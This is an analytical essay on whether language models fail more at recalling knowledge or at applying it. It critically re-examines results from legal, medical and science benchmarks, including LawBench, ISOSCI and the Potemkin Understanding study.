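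Four of these five models did better on the knowledge questions, and the fifth was close to chance on both tasks. GPT-4 scored 6.6 points higher on the knowledge questions, a gap of about two standard errors if each task has 500 questions. On this comparison, application is slightly harder than recall in LawBench, the opposite of the LegalBench result.

LawBench also tests whether supplying the rule helps. In one version of a sentencing task, the model gets the facts, the charge and the number of the relevant article, and has to predict the prison term. The other version adds the article's full text. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without the text and 81.91 with it, on a scale that rewards predictions for being close to the actual sentence. Most other models gained nothing either. One likely reason is that an article gives only a range of prison terms, and the court still has to weigh the facts to choose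 a sentence within that range.

A later study of Chinese law, *CLaw* (2025), found that models with better recall of statutes also tended to reason better about 254 cases. This is unsurprising, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. Doubao-1.5-Pro was an exception. It recalled statutes well but often failed to identify the right ones from the facts of a case, and did worse at this than some models with weaker recall. This suggests that knowing what a statute says and recognizing when it is relevant are partly separate skills.

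### Three law subjects in MMLU

MMLU has three law subjects. International Law covers topics such as human rights and the law of the sea, and Jurisprudence covers theories of law. Most Professional Law questions give the facts of a case and ask how American law would treat it. Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, scored very differently across the three subjects.

| MMLU subject | Gopher |
|---|---|
| International Law | 77.7% |
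| Jurisprudence | 71.3% |
| Professional Law | 44.5% |

The first two subjects have just over 100 test questions each, but a gap of 27 points or more is far too large to be due to chance. The gap fits the idea that applying a rule is harder when the model has to supply the rule itself, as in MMLU. The early low scores in Professional Law therefore don't conflict with GPT-4's high conclusion scores in LegalBench.

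The comparison is still rough because Professional Law questions are usually longer and depend on details of American law that models may have learned less well than the main theories of jurisprudence.

### Knowledge and reasoning in medicine

Medical exams also mix recall with application. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions from 11 benchmarks into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy". One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes a certain kind of poisoning in livestock. One reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbor's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are contracted. The solver has to work out that these signs suggest pesticide poisoning before choosing a treatment.

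Thapa and colleagues sorted thousands of questions with PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. They trained it on labeled questions from *MedXpertQA* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, then used it to predict labels for the other benchmarks. In total, 32.8% of all the questions were labeled reasoning-heavy.

Thapa and colleagues describe the original labels as expert annotations, but GPT-4o produced them. *MedXpertQA* estimates that about 4.3% of them were wrong. PubMedBERT agreed with the labels on 81% of 100 test questions, and a medical expert who labeled the same questions agreed with them on 79%. The expert's result suggests that the boundary between the categories is unclear, and that no classifier could have matched everyone's judgment much more closely.

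PubMedBERT may also have relied partly on question length. Reasoning questions tend to be longer, and a simple model given only the word count matched 72% of the labels. But a question with a long patient description can still require only one fact to answer.

The 32.8% figure is therefore approximate. In a second check, on 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the expert agreed with 85% of PubMedBERT's labels. If the disagreements were equally common in both groups, the expert would class about 0.85 × 32.8% + 0.15 × 67.2% = 38% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. *MediQAl* (2025) also sorted French medical questions automatically, and a manual review found 72 clear mistakes among 858 labels, or 8.4%. This error rate is lower, but the reviewers counted only explicit mislabeling, which is a more lenient test than asking an expert to label questions blind.

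Every model in the table did worse on the reasoning questions.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical, 8 billion parameters) | 56.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 36.0% | 12.4 |

Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of the benchmarks rather than from reasoning itself. MedXpertQA, one of the 11 benchmarks, was meant to be very hard and has about three times as many reasoning questions as knowledge questions, so it probably lowers the reasoning scores more than the knowledge scores. Comparing the two scores within each benchmark would be fairer.

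Chain of thought also has a different effect here than in mathematics. Writing out its steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.5 points on knowledge questions but by only 4.7 on reasoning questions. If the model had mainly lacked room to carry out the steps, its reasoning score should have risen more. The difficulty may be knowing which of a patient's symptoms matter and which diseases fit them, and a small model can't learn this by writing more. Some questions labeled as knowledge may also require some reasoning.

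Reasoning answers were also easier to disrupt. Thapa and colleagues started some responses with a wrong answer and a statement of doubt, and let the model continue. Llama's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 34.5% on knowledge questions and from 36.0% to 18.7% on reasoning questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost only three to five percentage points on each type of question, and o4-mini was almost unaffected.

### What decides the direction of the gap

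A simple model shows how application can be either easier or harder than recall. Suppose a language model knows a rule with probability k, and applying the rule takes n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability a. If errors are independent and we ignore guessing, the expected scores are:

| Task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Recall the rule | k |
| Apply a rule given in the prompt | aⁿ |
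| Apply the rule from memory | k × aⁿ |

Application from memory can't score higher than recall here, because the model needs both to know the rule and to use it correctly. In reality there are exceptions, since a model might follow a rule it can't state, as people do with rules of grammar. But when the prompt supplies the rule, application is easier than recall whenever aⁿ is greater than k. With k = 60% and a = 95%, a model would score 60% on recall and 95% on a one-step application. At ten steps the two scores would be about equal, and at twenty steps application would fall to 36%.

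Supplying the rule helps most when the model doesn't already know it. Guha and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on two versions of some LegalBench conclusion tasks, one that only named the rule and one that described it. The description clearly helped in four tasks, including the contract task and two of the diversity tasks. In the others it made little difference or lowered the score. GPT-3.5 may already have known those rules, or the cases may have been too hard even with the rule described.

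**Obscurity** lowers k. GPT-4 could answer most questions about well-known legal rules, but it rarely produced the right citation for a quotation, which might appear only a few times in its training text. Obscure rules are harder to recall and to apply from memory, but obscurity doesn't directly make them harder to apply when the prompt states them. A test with obscure recall questions and supplied rules can therefore make application look easy.

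**Adding steps** lowers aⁿ. The simplest diversity task has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim. The most complex has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, so the model has to compare more people's states and add up more dollar amounts. The prompt supplies the same rule in both tasks. The table gives the share of the 30 explanations per task that were correct.

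| Model | Simplest task | Most complex task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude-1 | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.7% | 6.7% |

Steps also differ in difficulty, so counting them is not enough. In LegalBench's hearsay task, a model decides whether a statement is hearsay, which means that someone made it outside court and a party is now using it to prove that its content is true. GPT-4 classified 97% of the standard examples correctly, but only 45% of those that were not hearsay because the party used the statement for another purpose. For example, a lawyer might quote a man's claim to be Napoleon to show that he was confused. Recognizing this takes only one step beyond the standard case, but GPT-4 usually missed it even though its prompt included the rule.

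## Can missing knowledge be told apart from failed application?

A model that gets the Hardy–Weinberg problem wrong may not have learned the rule, may have learned it but not retrieved it for this problem, or may have made an algebra mistake. Thapa and colleagues sorted medical questions into knowledge and reasoning questions, but this sorting doesn't show why a model failed, because a model can get a reasoning question wrong for lack of a fact.

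Researchers have tried to distinguish missing knowledge from failed application by matching problems, supplying hints, splitting solutions into steps and combining many judgments in one question. Experiments with hints have come closest, but each of these designs can make one kind of failure look like another.

### Matched pairs of problems

Suppose two problems require the same steps but different knowledge. If a model solves only one of them, the steps are probably not the obstacle, so the model may lack the knowledge for the other. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, built a test on this idea. It has 144 pairs of short problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, such as this one:

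| | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K fill 49.2 liters. What is the pressure? | A weak acid has a concentration C of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. What is the pH (a measure of acidity)? |
| Knowledge | PV = nRT, with R = 0.0821 | pH = −log √(KₐC) |
| Answer | About 1.0 atmosphere | About 2.87 |

Both problems require the solver to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a partner for each starting problem. Three language models then rated each pair on whether the two problems had matching steps, required separate knowledge, were equally difficult and were complete. About half of the 429 candidate pairs passed.

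Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one. In two of them, both were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning version solves and the standard version doesn't. Let k₁ be the number of pairs with a gain only on the first problem, k₂ the number with a gain only on the second, and k₁₂ the number with gains on both. The *knowledge-dependence ratio* is

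(k₁ + k₂) / (k₁ + k₂ + k₁₂).

Of the 69 pairs that showed gains, 63 (91.3%) improved on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning would have helped with both problems, since the steps are the same. They conclude that reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve knowledge.

This doesn't follow, because gains were so rare that few pairs would have gains on both problems by chance. The last column below shows our own calculation of how many such pairs to expect if the two gains were unrelated. With Qwen3-32B, for example, reasoning brought gains on 14 of the 144 first problems and 7 of the 144 second ones, so we would expect about 144 × (14/144) × (7/144) = 0.7 pairs with both.

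| Comparison | Gain on one problem only | Gain on both | Expected on both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 17 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.7 |
| All five | 63 | 6 | 1.9 |

With 1.9 double gains, the ratio would be about 97.4%. More generally, if every problem has the same independent chance g of a gain, the ratio is 2(1 − g)/(2 − g), which approaches 100% as gains become rare. Here g was only about 5%.

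Six double gains are about three times as many as we would expect if gains were unrelated, and six or more would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred times. If anything, this suggests that gains carry over between problems with the same steps. But four of the six come from one comparison, and the two problems in a pair share an answer format and a rough level of difficulty, which could also make gains coincide.

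Even a perfect reasoning mode would get a high ratio. Suppose the standard version solves 62% of the problems, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and the reasoning version corrects every error. If errors are independent, the standard version fails both problems in 0.38² = 14% of pairs and at least one in 1 − 0.62² = 62%. The ratio would be 77% because most of the failed pairs had only one error to correct. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is an upper bound, since better reasoning might help only with the harder problem of a pair. A more informative test would use only the pairs where the standard version failed both problems and count how often reasoning corrected one or both.

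Many of the gains may not be real improvements either. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed without it, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. We would expect gains and losses to be nearly equal if switching on reasoning mostly changed answers at random. Random changes would also tend to affect one problem at a time.

Missing answers add more noise. Across all the benchmarks in the study, 23% of requests produced no valid response, mostly because it hit a length limit. On IsoSci, Qwen3-32B had 88 invalid responses out of 288 with reasoning and 86 without, and the main analysis counts these as wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues repeated the calculation for three of the comparisons using only valid responses, and 34 of 36 gains (94.4%) were on just one problem in a pair. If gains on the two problems were unrelated, we estimate that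 about one pair in this smaller set would show gains on both, and two did. The estimate is rough because the paper gives the number of remaining problems but not how many complete pairs they form.

### Whether the pairs really match

In two of the paper's three example pairs, the problems require different steps as well as different knowledge. The acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. In another pair, water flows through a pipe that widens from 2 to 3 cm, and the solver has to square the diameters to compare the areas. Its partner, about gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly. A model that failed to square the diameters would get only the pipe problem wrong, and this error would appear in the ratio as a lack of knowledge.

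Both problems in the third pair require finding the probability that a sample average falls within a given range. One is about people's oxygen intake and the other about salt solutions, but both use the same statistical rule and need no physics or chemistry. The official answer to the salt problem is also wrong. It is given as 0.6247, the same as for the oxygen problem. The standard error is 0.042/√36 = 0.007, so the range from 0.836 to 0.859 runs from 2 standard errors below the mean of 0.850 to about 1.3 above it, which gives a probability of about 0.878. A model that calculated both correctly would get credit only for the oxygen problem.

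Some of the scores are also suspicious. GPT-4o-mini beat o3-mini by 25 points on IsoSci and by 28 points on the study's MMLU physics questions, although o3-mini was 19 points ahead on the much harder GPQA Diamond. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is worse at retrieving knowledge, but it seems at least as likely that the grading program misread its answers.

IsoSci also provides little evidence on whether written steps help with calculation. Every model was prompted to think step by step, so the standard versions could write a chain of thought too. The problems take only three to five steps, so extra reasoning has less room to help than it would in a long derivation.

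*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) uses a different kind of matching, keeping the mathematics the same but replacing scientific terms with invented ones. Accuracy without examples fell from 55–88% to 2.5–14%. The researchers conclude that models recognize which formula to use from keywords. They are probably right, but relying on keywords isn't necessarily a weakness. A physicist who read about "zorb" and "flim" instead of pressure and volume might not know which law to use either.

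### Reasoning as a way to retrieve facts

Other studies show that reasoning helps models retrieve knowledge, though IsoSci does not. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models on simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps, and found that reasoning let them answer some that they could hardly ever answer without it. Reasoning seemed to help both because the extra text gave the models more computation, regardless of its content, and because writing down related facts made the right one easier to retrieve.

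*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's by 12 points on direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, and 19 on reversed ones, such as which band first played at a certain club. Leading models needed reasoning to recall 10–20% of the facts. A wrong answer given without reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is missing.

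These gains seem to conflict with the results of Wang, Wang and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought made almost no difference on the knowledge benchmarks they used. Those benchmarks included multiple-choice tests, and seeing the right answer among the options may already prompt a model to recall it. The models they tested were also mostly smaller.

### Supplying hints

Another approach is to give the model what it may be missing and see whether its answer improves. For *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions with their answers and had it write two kinds of hint. A declarative hint lists the facts needed, and a procedural hint outlines the steps without the facts. For the Hardy–Weinberg problem, a declarative hint could give the formulas q² and 2(1 − q)q. A procedural hint could tell the model to find the allele's frequency from the share of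 people with the cancer, then use that frequency to find the share of carriers.

The researchers tested 32 models, 11 of which were successive training stages of a single model, on 13 datasets. They scored each hint by the share of errors it removed:

score = (e₀ − e₁)/e₀,

where e₀ is the error rate without the hint and e₁ the rate with it. A hint that lowered the error rate from 40% to 30% would remove a quarter of the errors. The published scores use a larger scale than this formula, so they are only useful for comparing hints and datasets.

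| Dataset | Procedural hint | Declarative hint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 5.14 | 2.15 | 6.68 |
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic problems) | 5.15 | 3.70 | 7.69 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.17 | −0.06 | 1.45 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.01 | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| MATH, level 3 (high school mathematics) | 1.33 | 4.52 | 6.07 |
| MMLU, STEM | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
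| MMLU, humanities | 0.59 | 1.53 | 2.11 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.64 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 0.06 | 3.05 | 3.49 |

Declarative hints helped more on ten of the 13 datasets (nine according to the paper's text). The exceptions were GSM8K, MultiArith and CommonsenseQA, which the researchers describe as tasks with simple logic. GSM8K and MultiArith also require very few outside facts, so a declarative hint can add almost nothing.

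The high school mathematics result is more surprising, because declarative hints helped over three times as much as procedural ones. The researchers suggest that the models were too weak to follow a complicated plan. A list of the right theorems may also reveal most of the plan. The researchers mixed in irrelevant facts and shuffled the list so that its order wouldn't reveal the steps, but the list still contained the relevant theorems.

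For recall questions, a declarative hint can be the answer itself. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the only fact needed is that it is Canberra. This probably explains much of the benefit in MMLU's social sciences and in TruthfulQA. The advantage of declarative hints is therefore partly a product of the design, and it doesn't show that models lacked facts more often than they failed to apply them.

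I find the STEM result more informative. Even with both hints, the models corrected a smaller share of their errors in MMLU's STEM subjects than in any other dataset. If the hints were good, most of the remaining errors must have come from carrying out the plan, as in the experiments where GPT-4o Mini wrote working programs but couldn't calculate the results directly. But the hints may have been poor, since GPT-4 was fairly weak at college mathematics.

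### Facts taken from another model's reasoning

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 work through science questions and then extract general facts from its own reasoning, leaving out the details of each question. They gave these facts to smaller models as hints in the prompt. For comparison, they also gave each smaller model facts from its own reasoning. They also trained versions of the smaller models on written solutions to mathematics and science problems. The table gives scores on GPQA.

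| Model | With facts from its own reasoning | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on solutions | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on solutions | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Adding DeepSeek-R1's facts to the prompt raised every model's score by 13 to 15 points, more than the training did. But with the same facts, the trained versions still scored 7 to 11 points higher than the originals. They were probably better at using the facts, although they may also have known other useful facts that weren't in the prompt. Even with the facts provided, the best of these models got about 45% of the questions wrong.

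Li and colleagues acknowledge that these gains could mean either that the smaller models had never learned the facts or that they had learned them but didn't retrieve them. The list also includes only what DeepSeek-R1 identified as relevant, so it helps the smaller models choose the right rule, which is part of applying it.

The facts might also give away the answer. Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning by hand and found no leaks. They also gave each model facts from its own reasoning, and scores barely changed. This second check is weak, because a model's own reasoning could only leak the answer the model would have given anyway.

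In their best experiment, Li and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but doesn't retrieve. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics, and it got better at science questions too. They then extracted the facts that this version used and turned them into quiz questions. On facts from GPQA problems, the original model answered 72.3% correctly and the trained one 73.0%. On facts from MMLU-Pro problems, the figures were 82.5% and 81.5%. So the mathematics training had apparently not added these facts.

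When the original model received the facts in its prompt, it scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59.0% when it received facts from its own reasoning. This gain of almost five points suggests that the model knew most of the facts but didn't bring them up when they were relevant, although the facts it lacked could also account for the whole gain, since it failed about 18% of the quiz questions. Li and colleagues could check this by supplying only the facts that the original model got right in the quiz.

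The same team also found cases where extra reasoning seemed to do more than retrieve knowledge. They selected 1,260 questions from a collection of 15,567 science questions that o3-mini or o4-mini failed with a small reasoning budget and solved with a large one. Human reviewers attributed 90% of the failures in a sample to insufficient reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge. This contrasts with what Abdaljalil and colleagues concluded from IsoSci, but the team had chosen tasks that need several steps of reasoning, so the results may not apply to shorter problems.

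### Splitting solutions into steps

Another way to find the cause of a failure on a long problem is to test each step on its own. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 449 problems from university homework and exams, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. Instructors wrote the solutions and used the problems in their courses. A model gets credit for a problem only if all the required values are right. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 59.69%.

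A smaller OpenAI model split each instructor's solution into a series of short questions with checkable answers, and people reviewed the results. In one problem, the solver has to find the current in a wire joining two electrodes that have a charged, slightly conducting material between them. The solution has 11 steps, including recalling the formula for how the charge decays over time, differentiating it and substituting into an earlier equation. Two terms then cancel, so the current is zero.

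Gao and colleagues analyzed the problems that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had failed. For each step, they gave the model the original problem, all the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next short question. On the problems without images, it typically got 80% to 90% of these questions right. They conclude that many failures don't come from missing facts or an inability to carry out single steps.

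But 80–90% per step is not very high for a long solution. The problems without images that Gemini 3 Flash failed had 10.9 steps on average. By our own calculation, the model would get one or two steps wrong in a typical problem of that length, and at 85% per step it would complete an 11-step solution only 0.85¹¹ = 17% of the time. Failures on single steps could therefore explain every failed problem, without any separate difficulty in combining steps.

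The averages also don't show what kind of failure this is. A model might have a 15% chance of a slip at every step, or it might do nearly every step perfectly and always fail on one or two. In the second case, it probably lacks a particular fact or skill. Gao and colleagues ran each step eight times, so they could have told these cases apart, but they report accuracy by step position, averaged over problems. They also don't separate steps that require recalling a fact from steps that require applying one, although their example contains both.

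Particular difficult steps probably matter more to whether Gemini 3 Flash solves a problem than the number of steps does, at least for problems without images. If every step were equally risky, the model would fail longer problems more often. But the text problems it solved averaged about 10.6 steps (our calculation from the published averages), and those it failed averaged 10.9. The gap was somewhat larger for problems with images, which averaged 11.0 steps when solved and 12.4 when failed.

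In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash part of the solution and asked for the final answer. A list of the short questions helped much less than the same list with answers. One correct intermediate answer helped nearly as much as a long list of questions without answers. This suggests that the main difficulty was getting the right result rather than knowing what to work out next. Answers from late in a solution are a poor test of this because they may be almost the same as the final answer, but adding answers helped most in the middle of the solution.

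### Combining several judgments

*Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle several pieces of knowledge at once. It uses 21,525 statements from university textbooks, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a false version of almost all of them. One true statement is that the matrix equation Ax = b can be solved by multiplying both sides by the inverse of A, which gives x = A⁻¹b. In the false version, only the left side is multiplied, which gives x = b.

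Each question contains eight to ten statements and asks which are true or which are false. The model chooses among four to eight options, each listing two to four statements, such as "I, III and VII". DeepSeek-R1 judged 69.28% of single statements correctly but answered 48.99% of these combined questions correctly. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of understanding many statements together.

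The two scores are hard to compare because guessing gives 50% on single statements and only about 17% with six options. If we correct both for guessing in the same way as for MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 scores 39% on each. This correction is crude, since a model can rule out some options, but it removes the fall.

A better comparison is with how often a model would choose the right option if it judged each statement separately. At 69.28% accuracy per statement, it would judge all nine statements correctly only about 4% of the time. But it doesn't need to get them all right, because it can choose the option closest to its own judgments. For our own calculation, we assumed nine statements, three of which belong in the answer, and six options that each list three statements. We also assumed that the errors are independent and the wrong options are random.

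| Model | Single statements | Combined questions, expected | Combined questions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.28% | about 46% | 48.99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.89% | about 42% | 37.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.11% | about 29% | 25.31% |

DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than expected, so the need to make several correct judgments can account for its whole drop. The other two models did about four or five points worse than expected. They may have had some trouble judging many statements at once, but the simplifying assumptions could also explain differences this small. The real options vary in length, for example, and a model may be more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one.

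The number of options alone makes a large difference. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.08% with four options and 44.85% with ten. They also measured the share of statements it judged correctly within each question, which averaged 64.50% across questions, about five points lower than its accuracy on single statements. If the model read all of a question's statements together in that test, this drop is a more direct estimate of how much handling many statements at once lowers accuracy.

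Encyclo-K doesn't test application in the sense used here, because judging a textbook statement is different from using it on a new case. A model could recognize that x = b is the wrong solution to the matrix equation and still make a mistake when solving one itself.

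## Do models misuse concepts that they define correctly?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) directly compares recall with application by having seven models define concepts and then use them on new cases. If a model defines a concept correctly but then applies it wrongly, the paper calls the wrong answer a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades.

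The paper's opening example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Four lines ending in "day", "light", "way" and "night" follow the scheme, but changing "way" to "road" would break it. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly. When it had to write text that followed the scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and it then recognized that they didn't.

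GPT-4o could therefore state the rule and check a rhyme, but it failed to produce one. Producing a rhyme is harder than checking one because the word has to fit the line's meaning as well as rhyme. A person might also think of a bad rhyme first but would usually notice and replace it, whereas a model that answers directly can't go back and change a word.

### How the study tested definitions and uses

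The study covers 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku. Nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The other eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something because of what one has already spent on it.

Each model defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

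| Task | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decides whether something is an instance of the concept | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme (a near rhyme)? |
| Generate | Writes an instance that meets extra constraints | Write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" |
| Edit | Changes a text so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | Complete a haiku that has a part missing |

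The potemkin rate measures errors on these tasks, counting only the concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
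| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying, about the same at generating and worse at editing. Written reasoning therefore had no clear benefit here, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

### What the rates mean

Classification questions have two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on these questions so that guessing would give a potemkin rate of 1. The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, not 55%.

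Doubling the error rate is a sensible correction for guessing, like the one for MMLU scores. An error rate of 27.5% corresponds to guessing on 55% of the questions.

The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing. An appendix caption mentions doubling only for classification, and the reported rates are consistent with this. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash has a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every response failed. If 1.00 were a doubled rate, half of the responses would have succeeded and the standard error would be well above zero.

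A similar check works for editing. GPT-4o's editing rate in game theory is 0.36, with a standard error of 0.05. If 0.36 is an ordinary error rate on 90 answers, its standard error should be √(0.36 × 0.64/90), or about 0.05. If 0.36 were a doubled error rate of 18%, its standard error would be about 0.08. The models therefore got about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong, and halving all three rates would wrongly reduce this to 20%.

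The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 edits. The researchers could check those edits automatically. They judged the literary edits themselves and hired psychologists to judge the edits about biases, so they collected far fewer of both.

### Results by subject

The next table converts the appendix results to plain error rates and averages them over the seven models (our calculation).

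| Subject | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models recognized examples fairly well but usually failed to construct one. With psychological biases, they usually wrote good examples but often disagreed with the experts about whether someone else's text showed a bias.

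Some of the game theory tasks require much more than knowing the definition. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, and no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A prompt might ask for a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with a probability of 0.3. The model has to find payoffs that make both of Player 2's options equally good. For example, one option could have a payoff of 7 if Player 1 takes Action 1, and the other a payoff of 3 if Player 1 takes Action 2, with zero otherwise. The two options are then equally good because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. Player 1's payoffs have to balance in the same way. A model could understand the concept and still get this calculation wrong.

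One of the constraints seems impossible to meet. For a symmetric game, the prompt could require every number in the payoff table to be unique, even across the two players. But players who choose the same action in such a game get the same payoff, so some numbers have to appear twice. This problem affects only one of the nine game theory concepts, so it can't explain most of the failures.

The labels for psychological biases are uncertain for a different reason. The 40 texts come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is private and hides her phone from him. Three psychologists voted on whether the writer showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree about this, so some of the models' answers that were counted as errors may be differences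 of opinion.

The results for single models are also imprecise, because each model generated only one response per concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when generating examples of biases, but it gave at most eleven responses. It misclassified about 31% of the texts about biases.

### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who can define a concept correctly can normally use it, and that exams designed for people may therefore be invalid for models. But they did not test any people on their tasks. Students can memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so the human potemkin rate is surely above zero.

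Some of the tasks would be difficult even for people who understand the concept. Many people who can describe a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write 14 lines of iambic pentameter in a fixed rhyme scheme without using pronouns, which the random constraints could forbid.

The researchers reply that their tasks are not too hard for people, and their appendix shows mistakes that they think people would not make. However, they chose these examples to illustrate such mistakes, so they can't show how often people would fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that no human who could give the definition would fail in these ways, but the potemkin study has no data on people to support it. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly and calculate their failure rates in the same way.

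Another objection is that a single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even in a person. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledged this and simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they counted it as seeming to understand the concept. They then tested it on ten more classification questions. Making the first test stricter improved the results only modestly.

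This is some evidence that the errors were not limited to a few concepts the models had never learned. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with 95% accuracy would meet it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if its errors were independent.

### Do models agree with their own examples?

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may apply different ideas at different times. To investigate this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested the original seven models and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. They asked each model for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own text and asked whether that text was an example of the concept.

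The study also includes an automated test based on MMLU questions. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers asked it to write and answer five related questions, then grade its own answers. They doubled the disagreement rates in both tests, but the table shows the rates before doubling.

| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Gave an unexpected grade in the MMLU test |
|---|---|---|
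| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Overall | 11% | 31% |

Some models were clearly inconsistent. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with its own examples 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with its own examples, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating and editing, even though it was one of the two least consistent models. Inconsistency therefore can't be the main cause of every model's errors.

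### Is 0.62 really a lower bound?

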